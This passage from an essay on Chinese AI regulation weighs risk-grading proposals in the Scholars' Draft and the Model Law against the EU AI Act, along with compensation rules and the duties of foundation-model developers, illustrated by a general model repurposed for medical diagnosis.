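Company A's model illustrates his difficulty, because nobody classifying it at launch could know that B would turn it into a diagnostic tool. The Scholars' Draft resorts to computing power and number of users, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same performance with less computing power.

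Still, a law can sort systems usefully without measuring their risks precisely. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, a Chinese article, proposes using the principle of proportionality to set grades and match duties to them, and a regulatory sandbox to give companies room to experiment. Chinese standard-setters also seem to think that grading is workable. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reported that the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 refined the country's classification of AI risks and added principles for grading them. This does not show that the grades will be accurate, but imperfect grades can be corrected, and the Scholars' Draft requires the authorities to adjust their grading standards as technology and uses change (Article 61).

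Lin is right that sorting by risk allows some harm, as does any system short of a ban, including the approval of medicines. Both drafts therefore have compensation rules as well as safety duties.

*人工智能风险的法律规制*, the 2024 article in the journal 法律科学, criticizes the EU's AI Act on different grounds, arguing that its four risk tiers (prohibited, high, limited and minimal) are unscientific and rigid. It proposes that China regulate the users of AI or the products that contain it. Regulators would focus on developers and their systems only where national security or major public safety was at stake, and would otherwise let developers regulate themselves. For harm caused by businesses, the article relies mainly on compensation claims.

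In the example, that would put most of the burden on B's product and the hospital, which is sensible up to a point because the hospital knows its patients and A does not. This differs less from the EU's approach than it seems to, because the Act's high-risk tier is itself largely a list of settings, such as hiring, education and credit. The Scholars' Draft combines critical AI with separate rules for medicine and other fields, and Wang Yi also wants the same law to use grading and take account of the setting.

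Compensation claims are a weak substitute for duties on the model's developer when the hospital cannot inspect the model and the patient cannot prove where the error began. Zhou Hui, one of the Model Law's drafters, argues in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024) that a foundation model's risks reach society through the applications built on it, and that the company running the model is well placed to find and reduce them. One correction by A could protect patients at every hospital whose software uses its model.

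Zhou says the obstacles to these companies doing the work well include their self-interest, vague ethical rules and a shortage of computing power for testing. Article 43 of the Model Law calls for an outside supervisory body to address this kind of problem, but version 1.0 does not specify who would choose its members or whether it could stop a release.
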